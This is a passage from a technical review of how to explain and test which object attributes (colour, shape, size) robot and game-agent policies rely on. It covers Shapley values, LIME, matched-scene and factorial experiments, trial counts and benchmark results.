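The superpixel gets 10 under every policy. The attribute switches separate A from B, but they give (5, 5) for C. If colour is switched first, the speed stays at 0 when the blue ball becomes a red ball, then rises to 10 when the red ball becomes a red cube. Shape is credited with the whole increase in this order and colour in the other, so each averages 5. These scores could easily be misread as meaning that either attribute alone would produce half the speed. That is true under D, but a red ball gets a speed of 0 under C and 10 under E. With only two switches, the simplest remedy is to report the speeds for all four objects, so that readers can calculate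 the interaction directly.

The numbers change again with a different baseline. C gets (10, 0) against a blue cube, because only the colour differs, and (0, 10) against a red ball. Both answers are correct, but neither shows that C needs both attributes.

LIME has a similar ambiguity in its closeness weights. Suppose one samples the four objects equally often and takes D² as the number of switches turned off. For policy C, the two coefficients then both equal

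$$\frac{10}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}.$$

The coefficients are close to 5 when σ is large and close to 10 when it is small. With a small σ, they describe the effect of changing one attribute of the red cube, while with a large σ they average over all four objects. A report of the coefficients is therefore incomplete without σ.

Attribute switches also require a way to change each attribute. Painting over a patch takes one line of code, but turning a cube into a ball while keeping its colour, position and shadow requires a simulator or a good image editor.

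### LIME and Shapley values in robot control

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) applies LIME to policies that receive a list of named state variables instead of an image. It uses the tabular version of LIME and produces an explanation for each action the agent could take. The coefficients refer directly to properties, but only because the policy's inputs are already named properties.

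*ReShap* (2026) describes a method for agents that use a convolutional network to condense each state into a short list of features. The method computes Shapley values for these features in every state the agent visits, and fits decision trees and regressions that imitate the whole policy. Because the features come from a neural network, a feature's high Shapley value doesn't identify an attribute until someone finds out what the feature represents.

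*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies Shapley values to a VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT. Its switches are whole inputs: the scene camera, the wrist camera, the robot's own state and the instruction. Kim and Park divided a successful run into three to six phases, at points where the movement changed, and gave each input a separate switch in each phase. They explained whether the robot completed the task, rather than a single action, and restarted the run for every setting of the switches. A run with five phases has 20 switches, and their 128 random orders of the switches require 2,688 runs for one task.

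In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important input changed from one phase to the next. In the tasks that tested different goals, for example, the instruction mattered most near the start. The importance rankings were fairly similar whether Kim and Park replaced the inputs with averages, grey, blur or noise (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.82). They were also better than rankings based on the immediate change in action at identifying the inputs whose removal made the robot fail (0.81 against 0.67, where higher is better).

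This partly answers the objection in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) that LIME and SHAP explain single outputs, while a robot makes hundreds of interdependent decisions per second. Kim and Park account for later consequences, but only at the level of whole cameras. If the wrist camera matters during grasping, the reason could be the object's colour, its shape or the position of the gripper. None of these studies switched a visible attribute of an object on and off.

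### A comparison on game-playing agents

Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) compared LIME with a trained alternative, VisionMask, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*. VisionMask is a neural network that takes a game screen and produces a mask for each action the agent could take. They train a separate network for each agent so that the part of the screen a mask keeps leads the agent to choose that action, while the part it hides leaves the agent undecided. A penalty keeps the mask small.

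They tested it on five games and a driving simulator. The table shows how often the agent chose the same action when it saw only the part of the screen each method marked as important. RISE is a heatmap method based on random masks.

| Environment | LIME | RISE | VisionMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 78.7% | 80.5% | 95.9% |
| Enduro | 88.1% | 90.3% | 98.7% |
| Seaquest | 90.1% | 92.0% | 99.6% |
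| Ms. Pac-Man | 84.5% | 92.6% | 98.7% |
| VizDoom | 72.1% | 83.8% | 87.8% |
| Highway driving | 77.8% | 82.5% | 98.1% |

VisionMask scored highest in all six environments, but it had been trained on almost exactly this test, while LIME and RISE had not been trained on the agent. It also came first in all six on a different measure, which restores pixels in order of importance and tracks the probability of the chosen action. Its lead over RISE on this measure ranged from 67.6 against 38.0 in Super Mario Bros to 41.2 against 39.1 in Enduro. The scores depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 67.5 on this measure when the scene's background replaced them and 51.7 when black did.

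Zuo and colleagues also removed highlighted objects to see whether the action changed. When they removed the Piranha Plant in front of Mario, he jumped right instead of moving left, so the plant had affected his action. Erasing half the oxygen bar in Seaquest, a submarine game, came closer to testing a single attribute because it changed the bar's length. With the shorter bar, the agent stayed at the surface instead of diving.

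Sixty-three people viewed nine game situations with VisionMask's maps. More than 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. Participants answered yes or no to whether a map was reasonable and fitted their own understanding. They saw no maps from LIME or RISE and no deliberately wrong maps, and they did not have to predict what the agent would do next.

The survey therefore shows that people found the maps plausible, not that they understood the agents better. People would probably say yes to a map that highlights the red cube under any of policies A, B and C, since they would look at the cube too. If a policy relied on something absurd, people could even rate an accurate map lower than a false but sensible-looking one.

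### Runs that disagree and images that look unreal

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same image can give different explanations. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of variants, many of which address this instability. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable result needs. DLIME replaces random sampling with neighbours from clusters of the training data, and BayLIME can add prior knowledge to the regression. OptiLIME chooses the width σ to balance stability against fit. Knab and colleagues found that about half the variants had no public code and that many papers compared their method only with the original LIME, so it is hard to tell which fix works best.

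*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) found that LIME's instability was modest. The study explained each of 100 photographs ten times and measured how well the ten rankings of the top superpixels agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). LIME averaged 0.889. The study kept the segmentation fixed, however, so this figure excludes any disagreement caused by segmenting the image differently. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) examines segmentation in scanned documents, where it also determines which regions can receive a weight.

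A stable explanation can still be wrong if the altered images are poor. By default, LIME replaces a superpixel with its own average colour. If a uniformly red cube forms one superpixel, the replacement leaves the image unchanged, so the cube gets a weight of zero under all the policies in the table above. Lindl and colleagues found a similar failure in a photograph of a sticking plaster. They tried eight replacement colours, and none made LIME rank the plaster as the most important superpixel.

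LILI replaces LIME's flat colours with inpainting, in which a neural network fills the gaps with plausible content based on the surroundings. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images departs from real ones, from 30.5 to 6.7. An older inpainting network did worse than flat colour, at 56.5. LILI ranked the plaster first, and its explanations scored somewhat better on average, but agreement between runs fell to 0.852 and each explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4. All these tests used an image classifier, so the gains may not carry over to a robot policy.

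Realistic inpainting can also restore the object that the mask was meant to hide. When the mask left a thin rim of some rose hips visible, the network used the rim to paint the rose hips back in, and the classifier stayed confident. Extending the mask by eight pixels removed them. Similarly, if a mask misses the edge of a red cube, the inpainting network may restore the cube, and the surrogate will be fitted as if hiding the cube made no difference.

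## Testing attributes by changing them one at a time or in combination

One can test whether a policy uses an object's colour by changing only the colour, instead of hiding the whole object, and checking whether the robot acts differently. This needs no access to the network's internals, but does need altered scenes and enough runs of the policy to tell an effect from chance.

### Building matched scenes

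1. List the candidate attributes and choose at least two values for each, such as red and blue.
2. Choose the action target and the moment at which to measure it.
3. Build matched scenes: pairs that differ in one attribute and share the object's position, the lighting, the camera, the instruction and the robot's starting pose.
4. Run the policy on both scenes in each pair. If it starts from random noise, give it the same noise both times.
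5. Subtract one result from the other, average over the pairs and report the uncertainty.

If yᵢ is the action target in the original scene of pair i and yᵢ′ its value in the altered scene, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-y_i').$$

Changing attributes one at a time or in combination estimates the causal concept effect for scenes like those tested. *Veo-Act* (2026), for example, uses pairs of simulated scenes in which the object the robot should fetch starts at the same position, but only one scene contains a distractor. Each condition has 30 trials.

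An effect found in one context may not hold in another, so the matched scenes should cover several. *RoboView-Bias* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested grasping with 141 object colours while keeping the camera at a standard setting. It also used four starting positions, four shapes and three wordings of the instruction. Combining these fully would give 48 contexts, but the team changed only one at a time from a default, which gave nine. Every colour was tested in the same nine contexts. GPT-4o and then human reviewers checked that the object was clearly visible, and the team adjusted the scenes until more than 95% passed.

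### Simulators, edited images and real objects

| Way of making the change | Cost | Realism | Common side changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-rendering in a simulator | High at first, then low for each run | Consistent physics, but images may look artificial | Properties that the software ties together, such as size and mass |
| Editing camera images | Low: one written request per change | Often good in a single image, weak once the robot touches something | Shadows, neighbouring objects, disagreement between cameras |
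| Swapping real objects | High: a person resets every trial | Complete | Weight, gloss, grip, exact position |

A simulator gives the tightest control over object attributes. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used one to test policies trained on recordings of real robots. Their ranking of four policies matched the ranking on a real-world benchmark, though a random ordering would match it one time in 24. A matching ranking also doesn't show that recolouring an object has the same effect in simulation as in the real world. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated images still differ from real ones.

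Generative models can alter a photograph of the real scene instead. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a generative image editor to change the lighting or the background, or to add objects. The editor made four versions of each edit, and a vision-language model picked the best or rejected them all. The team then measured how unusual the policy's internal activations were on the edited images and used that to predict its success rate, without running it through a whole task. In more than 500 trials on a real robot, the predictions were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. They also report that lighting edits left the shadows unchanged and that the overhead and wrist cameras showed inconsistent versions of an added object.

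In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) simulated whole runs. They edited the overhead image, generated matching views for the other three cameras, and used a video model to predict what the robot would see after each action. They then rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. For their best policy, the video model correctly predicted that new distractors would harm performance least, new backgrounds more, and an unfamiliar target object most. In simulation, the policy also reached for a familiar banana when told to move a pink brush.

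However, the predicted success rates were too low, the runs lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports the opposite error, finding that video models are too optimistic about failures that depend on contact. An error that affects both scenes of a pair equally cancels out when their results are subtracted. This may well happen when only the colour changes, but changing the shape alters the contact itself, so the error may differ between the two scenes.

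Neither team edited a single property of the target object. Image editors seem better suited to changing colour and shape than layout. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that 88.9% of the colour edits and 90.2% of the shape edits to its test images were acceptable, compared with 38.5% of the edits to spatial relations. Even so, one colour edit in nine was unusable. *World-Gymnast* (2026) and *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) add distractors with a prompt that forbids moving or changing the original objects, but the prompt does not guarantee that those objects stay the same. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) checks that each edit stays mostly within an outline of the target object, and the same check would suit robot scenes.

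Testing with real objects avoids artificial images, but a red mug and a blue mug may also differ in weight or gloss, and they are hard to put back in exactly the same place. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, therefore randomised the starting position in every trial so that small differences in placement would average out. This makes the comparison fair but noisier.

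### When the change brings others with it

Size is the hardest attribute to change without changing anything else. An object of height H at distance Z has a height of fH/Z in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. If all its dimensions double, the object covers about four times as many pixels and looks as tall as the original would at half the distance. It may also become heavier. Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, points out that the LIBERO simulator gives every object the same density, so an object twice as large in each dimension weighs eight times as much. If the enlarged object no longer fits between the gripper's fingers, the robot will fail however well the policy perceives it.

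Changing an object's shape can also change how the robot must grasp it. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that recolouring a surface can leave the recorded action valid, while altering a cup's shape may make the grasp impossible. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tapers and twists target objects at three levels of severity. A policy that fails on these objects may not have recognised them, or its usual grip may have slipped. Xie and colleagues left size and shape out of their experiments because it is hard to write an expert controller that can handle any object.

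A reference controller would help distinguish the policy's own failures from those that occur because the change made the task physically harder. *WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater robots, runs one on the same altered scenes as the policy. When a hatch was shifted sideways, the policy failed every time and the reference controller succeeded every time, so the task was still possible. If the reference controller had also failed, that would have been weaker evidence about whether the task was possible, because it sometimes does worse than the policy. Without a reference controller, researchers can still measure how the robot moves before the gripper touches anything. If the robot approaches a small object and a large one in the same way and the large one then slips, the cause is probably mechanical.

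An object's distance can also affect success because of the robot's body. Yang and colleagues found that success peaked for objects about half a metre from the robot, which they attribute to the arm's reach.

Even changing an object's colour alters other visual properties. Turning a red cube dark blue lowers its brightness and, on a dark table, also weakens the contrast at its edges. To test hue alone, an experimenter should use two colours of equal brightness, then vary brightness separately.

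### Single changes and factorial designs

A single-change design starts from one scene and changes one attribute at a time. With five attributes of two values each, this takes six scenes. A full factorial design tests every combination, which takes 2⁵ = 32 scenes. The extra scenes show whether the effect of one attribute depends on another.

For colour and shape, let v(r, c) be the robot's speed toward an object, with r = 1 for red and c = 1 for a cube. The interaction contrast is

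$$I=v(1,1)-v(1,0)-v(0,1)+v(0,0).$$

It equals the effect of colour on cubes minus the effect of colour on balls. The table applies it to the five invented policies. The middle columns show what a single-change test starting from the red cube would measure.

| Policy | Speed lost, cube turned blue | Speed lost, cube turned into a ball | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 if red | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
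| B: 10 if a cube | 0 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 10 + 0 = 0 |
| C: 10 if red and a cube | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 10 |
| D: 5 for red plus 5 for a cube | 5 | 5 | 10 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 |
| E: 10 if red or a cube | 0 | 0 | 10 − 10 − 10 + 0 = −10 |

Changing one attribute at a time can be badly misleading, as it is with policy E. A blue cube and a red ball both still get the full speed, so the test would indicate that neither colour nor shape matters, although these are the only attributes the policy uses. The test gives the same wrong result for policy C if it starts from a blue ball. Testing the fourth scene as well reveals both errors.

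With success rates in place of speeds, the verdict also depends on what one takes "no interaction" to mean. The contrast above is zero when the losses from two changes add up. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, switched pairs of disturbances on and off and used a measure based on covariance. If s₁₀ is the success rate with only the first disturbance present, and so on, their measure simplifies to

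$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2},$$

which is zero when the success rates multiply. Xie and colleagues compare the success rate under both changes with the rate under the more harmful one alone. By that standard, 16 of their 21 pairs of factors had practically no compounding effect.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of unaltered scenes, 60% after either change alone and 35% after both. The contrast is +0.05, so the combination is slightly milder than the sum of the two losses. Fei and colleagues' measure is negative, which means the combination is worse than it would be if the effects were independent. By Xie and colleagues' measure, success is 42% lower than under the harder change alone. All three results are correct, so publishing all four success rates is safest, as it is with Shapley values.

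An interaction between attributes may also be mechanical. In *ROBOGATE* (2026), a study of failures in simulated grasping, low friction combined with high mass led to worse results than either alone would predict. Replacing a light wooden cube with a heavy, smooth one of a different colour could produce the same pattern even if the policy ignores colour.

The number of combinations in a full factorial test grows quickly with each added factor. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, varied an object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, along with three table heights and three camera viewpoints. That makes up to 1,089 combinations, and they ran more than 700 real trials on each of three tasks. To find out how few trials would have been enough, they used a statistical model to predict the score for every combination, then chose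 each next trial to be the most informative. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random choice. The approach should also work for colour and size, though they did not test those.

### One action or a whole run

The easiest test is to give the policy two versions of the same camera frame, one of them edited, and subtract one predicted action from the other. The robot never moves, so only the edit can cause the difference. But the result depends on the frame. *DERAIL* (2026) compares the actions that a policy predicts from the same image under four instructions. The actions were nearly identical at one point in a run and clearly different at another. A colour test could likewise miss a real effect if it used the wrong frame.

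Over a whole run, feedback can shrink or enlarge that first difference, and the success rate is a poor guide to how the policy acted. Xu made containers such as mugs heavier without changing their shape, and signalled the change through the instruction or the image. The added weight lowered the success rate, but most of the six VLA models lifted the heavy containers much as they had lifted the light ones.

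A disturbance can worsen a robot's movements even when the run still succeeds, which the success rate does not show. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) looks for such changes by comparing successful runs with and without disturbances. This leaves out the failed runs, where the movements may have changed most.

Success also differs from the choice of object. Yang and colleagues log every grasp of a wrong object, and one of their successful runs included such a grasp. Chavan and colleagues split success into stages:

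$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{pick})\,P(\text{lift}\mid\text{pick})\,P(\text{place}\mid\text{pick, lift}).$$

If an added object lowers only the first factor, the robot can still lift and place, and the problem is in selecting or reaching the target. A log of what the gripper touched can be used to tell whether the robot chose the wrong object or missed its grasp.

### Competitor objects

Another test leaves the target unchanged and adds a competitor object that matches it in one attribute. Suppose a robot has to fetch a red cube and goes to whichever object its policy assigns the higher speed. When the competitor is a red ball, policy A assigns the same speed to both objects and may take either, while policy B takes the cube. When the competitor is a blue cube, B may take either. Policy C takes the red cube both times, which shows that it uses colour, because the red and blue cubes differ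 only in colour. Policy D also takes the red cube both times, so the competitor test cannot distinguish it from C, but the factorial test can.

Changing an object's attributes doesn't show which ones the policy uses if the target is always in the same place, because the policy may simply go there. *WorldAug* (2026) addresses this on a real robot by testing competing objects that share either the target's shape or its colour, each with the target kept near one position and with it moved around the workspace. *LIBERO-VPro* includes a harsher test, in which another object takes the target's usual place.

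Any added object also makes the scene more crowded. *Distracted Robot* (2025) lists congestion and visual occlusion among the factors that change along with the distractors' colour, shape and size. To account for crowding, Chavan and colleagues included competitors that match the target in neither colour nor shape. If the target is red, the harm done by a colour match is the difference in the policy's performance with a red ball and with, say, a green ball in the same spot.

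### How many trials

Suppose a robot picks up red cubes in 90% of trials and blue cubes in 70%. With n trials per colour, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{n}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{n}}.$$

With n = 20, the standard error of the difference is 0.122, so the gap of 0.20 is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. With n = 100, the standard error is 0.055 and the gap is about 3.7 standard errors. If the true rates are 90% and 70%, an experiment with 20 trials per colour will detect the difference about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 59 trials per colour. If the true rates are 70% and 60%, that takes about 350 trials per colour.

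Many robot experiments are much smaller. Liao and colleagues write that typical evaluations use fewer than 15 trials per task. At that size the formula above breaks down, since ten successes in ten trials would give a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval is more reliable. For an observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

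*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) tabulates the range of true success rates compatible with the results of ten trials. Nine successes are compatible with a true rate of 60% to 98%, and seven with 40% to 89%. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) instead calculates the probability that the apparently worse policy is actually better. This probability is 11% when one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and the other in 11 of 17.

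Matched scenes allow a sharper comparison. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, recommends McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the two outcomes differ. If red succeeds in 18 of 20 pairs and blue in 14, the strongest evidence for a difference would be four pairs in which only red succeeded and none in which only blue did. By chance, four differing pairs would all favour the same colour one time in eight, so even this is weak evidence. Graded scores help more. The review cites a gap that took 80 trials to establish using only success or failure, and 18 using a continuous score. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines such scores with tests that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

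Detecting interactions takes the most data. An interaction estimate combines the errors of four success rates instead of two, so detecting an interaction as large as a simple effect takes roughly twice as many trials per scene and four times as many in total. Testing many attributes also produces false alarms. With ten irrelevant attributes and the usual 5% significance threshold, the chance that at least one seems to matter is 40%.

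*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that support for claims about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. A hundred trials with one cube and one ball show how the policy treats those two objects, but not how it would treat others.

### The two RoboView-Bias coefficients

An attribute with 141 values has no single difference to report. Liu and colleagues therefore summarise the spread. Let SR(v, c) be the success rate for value v of attribute V in context c, and let σ and μ be the standard deviation and mean over the values. The Bias Coefficient averages their ratio over contexts:

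$$CV(V\mid c)=\frac{\sigma_v[SR(v,c)]}{\mu_v[SR(v,c)]+\epsilon},\qquad CV_{SR}(V)=\mathbb{E}_c\big[CV(V\mid c)\big].$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The Interaction Effect Coefficient shows how much this ratio for one attribute, V, varies with the value w of another, W:

$$IEC(V;W)=\mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{\sigma_w[CV(V\mid w,c)]}{\mu_w[CV(V\mid w,c)]}\right].$$

A simple example that ignores ε has one context, two colours and two camera positions. From the front, the robot succeeds with 100% of red objects and 80% of blue ones. The mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the coefficient for colour is 0.11. From the side, it succeeds with 30% of red objects and 10% of blue ones. The standard deviation is still 0.1, but the mean is 0.2, so the coefficient is 0.50. Changing the colour from red to blue lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points from either position,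 but the "bias" is more than four times as large from the side.

The Interaction Effect Coefficient has the same problem. The values 0.11 and 0.50 have a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.19, so the coefficient is 0.64, even though the interaction contrast for the same four success rates is 1.0 − 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0. A large coefficient may therefore mean only that the robot does worse from some camera positions than from others.

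Chance raises the Bias Coefficient as well, and most of all when success is rare. If a policy ignores colour and succeeds with probability p, the measured rates still vary from colour to colour. With n independent runs per case, the coefficient comes out at roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

Liu and colleagues ran each case five times, so a policy with no colour preference would score about 0.15 at a 90% success rate and 0.89 at 20%. Their VLA model, π0, scored 0.38 for colour at an average success rate of 54%, where the formula gives 0.41 for a policy with no colour preference. The comparison is rough, because success also varied between contexts, but a coefficient of that size is not evidence of a colour preference. Each colour's success rate, with its interval, would be more informative.

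## What attribute tests have found about colour, shape and size

Researchers have tested colour far more often than shape, and have rarely tested size without also making the object easier or harder to grasp. Several studies rank the attributes, usually with colour at or near the top. The rankings depend on the training data, the part of the task and how much the experimenters changed each attribute, so none holds for robot policies in general.

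### 141 colours and three kinds of robot system

The widest test of colour is the RoboView-Bias benchmark. Its 2,127 task instances vary the colour of the object the robot has to grasp and the camera's position and angle. Liu and colleagues ran it on three systems: π0, which they fine-tuned on 350 demonstrations; MOKA, which uses a vision-language model to plan the movement and a separate detector to find the object; and SimpleAgent, which connects a vision-language model to a simple hand-written action routine.

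The table gives each system's success rate over all 141 colours and its Bias Coefficient, which is the spread of success rates across colours divided by their mean. The last column shows roughly what chance would produce if colour made no difference, calculated from the formula in the previous section with five runs per case.

| System | Success rate | Bias Coefficient for colour | Expected from chance |
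|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max | 47.8% | 1.07 | 0.47 |
| MOKA with GPT-4o | 23.9% | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| SimpleAgent with GPT-4o | 23.0% | 1.37 | 0.82 |
| MOKA with Qwen-VL-Max | 22.9% | 1.39 | 0.82 |

As the previous section showed, the coefficient for π0 is not evidence of a colour preference. The other four coefficients are well above chance, though low success rates inflate them. Multiplying each coefficient by the success rate gives a rough spread of 20 percentage points for π0, 32 for MOKA with either model, and about 50 for SimpleAgent with Qwen-VL-Max. By this measure, SimpleAgent has the most colour bias, whereas Liu and colleagues single out MOKA.

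A spread of 50 points is the largest possible. It means that, in a given scene, SimpleAgent succeeded nearly every time with some colours and failed nearly every time with the rest. SimpleAgent may depend strongly on colour, or its vision-language model may always give the same answer for the same image and a different one after almost any edit. One could test the second explanation by moving a red object a few millimetres at a time and seeing whether success varies just as much.

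Some of MOKA's trouble came from naming colours. Its vision-language model labelled the same block a "geometric object", a "block" or a "red block" at different times, and passed these descriptions to the detector. When Liu and colleagues replaced the colour words with the names of similar colours, the detector's confidence rose noticeably in 17.8% of cases, so the model's name for a colour was sometimes not the one the detector matched best. Adding a step that rewrites the instruction to describe the visible object cut MOKA's bias by 54.5% and helped the other two systems less. Part of the drop in MOKA's bias may only reflect a higher success rate.

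### Strong colours, and the colour used in training

All the systems did worse with grey, white and other weak colours than with strong ones such as red. Liu and colleagues think this probably comes from the vision models inside the systems.

A simpler possible explanation for π0 is that it does best with the colour it saw in fine-tuning. The benchmark's standard colour is red, and the 350 fine-tuning demonstrations varied only the object's starting position, its shape and the wording of the instruction, so the object was presumably red in all of them. Fine-tuning π0 again with grey objects would separate the two explanations. MOKA and SimpleAgent had no such training, so their difficulty with weak colours must have another cause, possibly poor contrast with the background.

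### Colour and camera position together

Liu and colleagues also tested combinations of colour and camera position in one fixed scene, with ten runs per combination. Their Interaction Effect Coefficient averaged 0.57 for the effect of camera position on colour bias and 0.30 for the reverse. They conclude that changing the viewpoint strongly amplifies colour bias. However, MOKA, one of the three systems, showed the opposite pattern, with figures of 0.42 and 0.51.

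The asymmetry may also come from the metric's flaw, described in the previous section, because success varied more between camera positions than between colours. The colour coefficient for π0 was 0.38 with the standard camera and 1.10 in the experiment that moved the camera.

There is stronger evidence that the camera itself has an effect. When the camera moved to entirely new positions, π0 succeeded 30% of the time and had a coefficient of 0.85, compared with about 0.68 expected by chance.

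### Colour against shape in mazes

The maze experiments from the first section forced a direct choice between the two attributes. The agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line usually preferred a yellow gem to a red line. (They left out runs in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem.)

In the original test, the agent might have gone to the gem because it could not see the line, rather than because it preferred the gem's colour. The agent sees the maze at 64 × 64 pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture to this size made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects, made the mazes smaller, trained 100 new agents and tested each on 1,000 mazes. Most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

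Whether agents followed colour or shape depended on the colour of the competing line and on the background. As the first section described, a green line drew many agents away from the gem. When the line was blue, some agents could no longer reach either object efficiently. The background textures did not contain the three colour components equally, and when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the background black, the red and green lines gave much more similar results.

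An agent's preference for colour or shape also depended on the random seed used in training. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, with nothing but the seed varied, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining good at the task.

### Look-alike objects in a robot's workspace

Chavan and colleagues set robots a similar choice. They used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a relatively small policy that learns from demonstrations of one task. In both tasks, the robot moves an object from a random position to a receptacle, which is fixed in the first task and randomly placed in the second. They trained on 100 scripted demonstrations per task, with no competitor objects in view, and the policy succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of clean scenes, respectively.

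The competitors matched the target in colour, in shape or in neither. The table shows two results from the second task, each from 600 simulated runs.

| Added to the scene | Robot picks the right object | Robot places it correctly once lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two receptacles of the right receptacle's shape | 97.5% | 33.9% |

With the colour-matched objects, the robot also lifted 93.8% of the objects it had chosen correctly. It could still carry out the movement, and its errors came from going to the wrong object. Chavan and colleagues conclude that the choice of object was most sensitive to colour and the choice of receptacle to shape.

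Comparing these figures with blind guessing tells us a little more. A policy that used only colour, and chose at random among four objects of the same colour, would pick the right one 25% of the time. The measured 39.2% suggests that something besides colour still helped. With three receptacles of the same shape, random choice gives 33.3%, almost exactly what the robot achieved. It behaved as though the receptacles' colours did not exist. (The comparison is rough, because some failures may have been fumbles.)

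These results are unsurprising given the training, because with a single object on the table, colour alone is enough to find it, as it is for the invented policy A in the red-cube example.

### Repairing the policy

Chavan and colleagues tried three remedies. The first, augmentation, pastes pictures of competitors into the training images while leaving the demonstrated actions unchanged. The second rewards the network for attending to the right thing at the right time. The third gives the policy a small picture of the target object or receptacle, depending on the stage of the task. The training loss for the full version is

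$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACT}}+\lambda_\phi\mathcal{L}_\phi+\lambda_+\big(1-\langle A,M_\phi\rangle\big)+\lambda_-\langle A,M_d\rangle.$$

The first term is the usual imitation error on the demonstrations, and the second is the error in predicting the current stage. A is the attention map of one part of the network, M_φ marks the pixels of the object or receptacle that matters at this stage, and M_d marks the pasted competitors. The last two terms penalise attention that misses the target or falls on a competitor. The λs are weights.

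They then tested the policies with a mixture of every kind of competitor, in simulation and on a UR3e, a small industrial arm.

| Policy | Task 1, simulated | Task 2, simulated | Task 1, UR3e | Task 2, UR3e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Augmentation only | 100.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| All three remedies | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Augmentation alone solved the first task, without anyone having to know which attribute was at fault. In the second task, the augmented policy ignored look-alikes but was poor at finding a receptacle that moves. Measurements inside the network support this. Adding competitors barely changed the augmented policy's internal state, but that state separated left-hand from right-hand receptacles less well than the full version's did.

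On the real arm, the standard and repaired policies did about equally well in clean scenes, with 17 successes each in the first task and 16 and 15 in the second. The rates are imprecise because each comes from only 20 trials. Thirteen successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 82%, and none with a rate of at most 16%. These ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is real. But the trials mixed all the competitors together, so we cannot tell from them whether colour or shape misled the real robot.

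Chavan and colleagues warn that their finding about colour and shape applies to the particular objects they used and needs repeating with fully counterbalanced attributes. In a counterbalanced test, every shape appears in every colour, and each combination serves as both target and competitor. Without this, colour could seem to matter more than it does, for example if the colour-matched competitor also resembled the target's shape while the shape-matched competitor had a very different colour.

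### Texture and size, one factor at a time

Other studies vary many factors one at a time and compare how much each change reduces performance. Xie and colleagues did this in 2023 with a real robot trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations. The robot had to pick up one of six named objects. They ran 12 trials in each new setting, or 24 to 36 per factor.

| What changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
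| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Other objects on the table | 80.6% |
| Texture of the table | 52.8% |
| Camera angle | 45.8% |

None of these is a property of the target object. Xie and colleagues altered the object itself only in simulation, where they gave it new textures. This harmed the policy about as much as moving the camera did. The textures included both plain colours and patterns, so the result does not separate the effect of colour from that of pattern.

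The ranking of the factors by how much they hurt performance also changed with the training data. New backgrounds hurt performance least on the real robot, but in simulation they hurt it more than new lighting or extra objects did. Xie and colleagues explain this by the variety of backgrounds in the real recordings. Raising the number of simulated training environments from 5 to 100 reduced the performance drop from every factor, from as much as 40 percentage points to less than 10.

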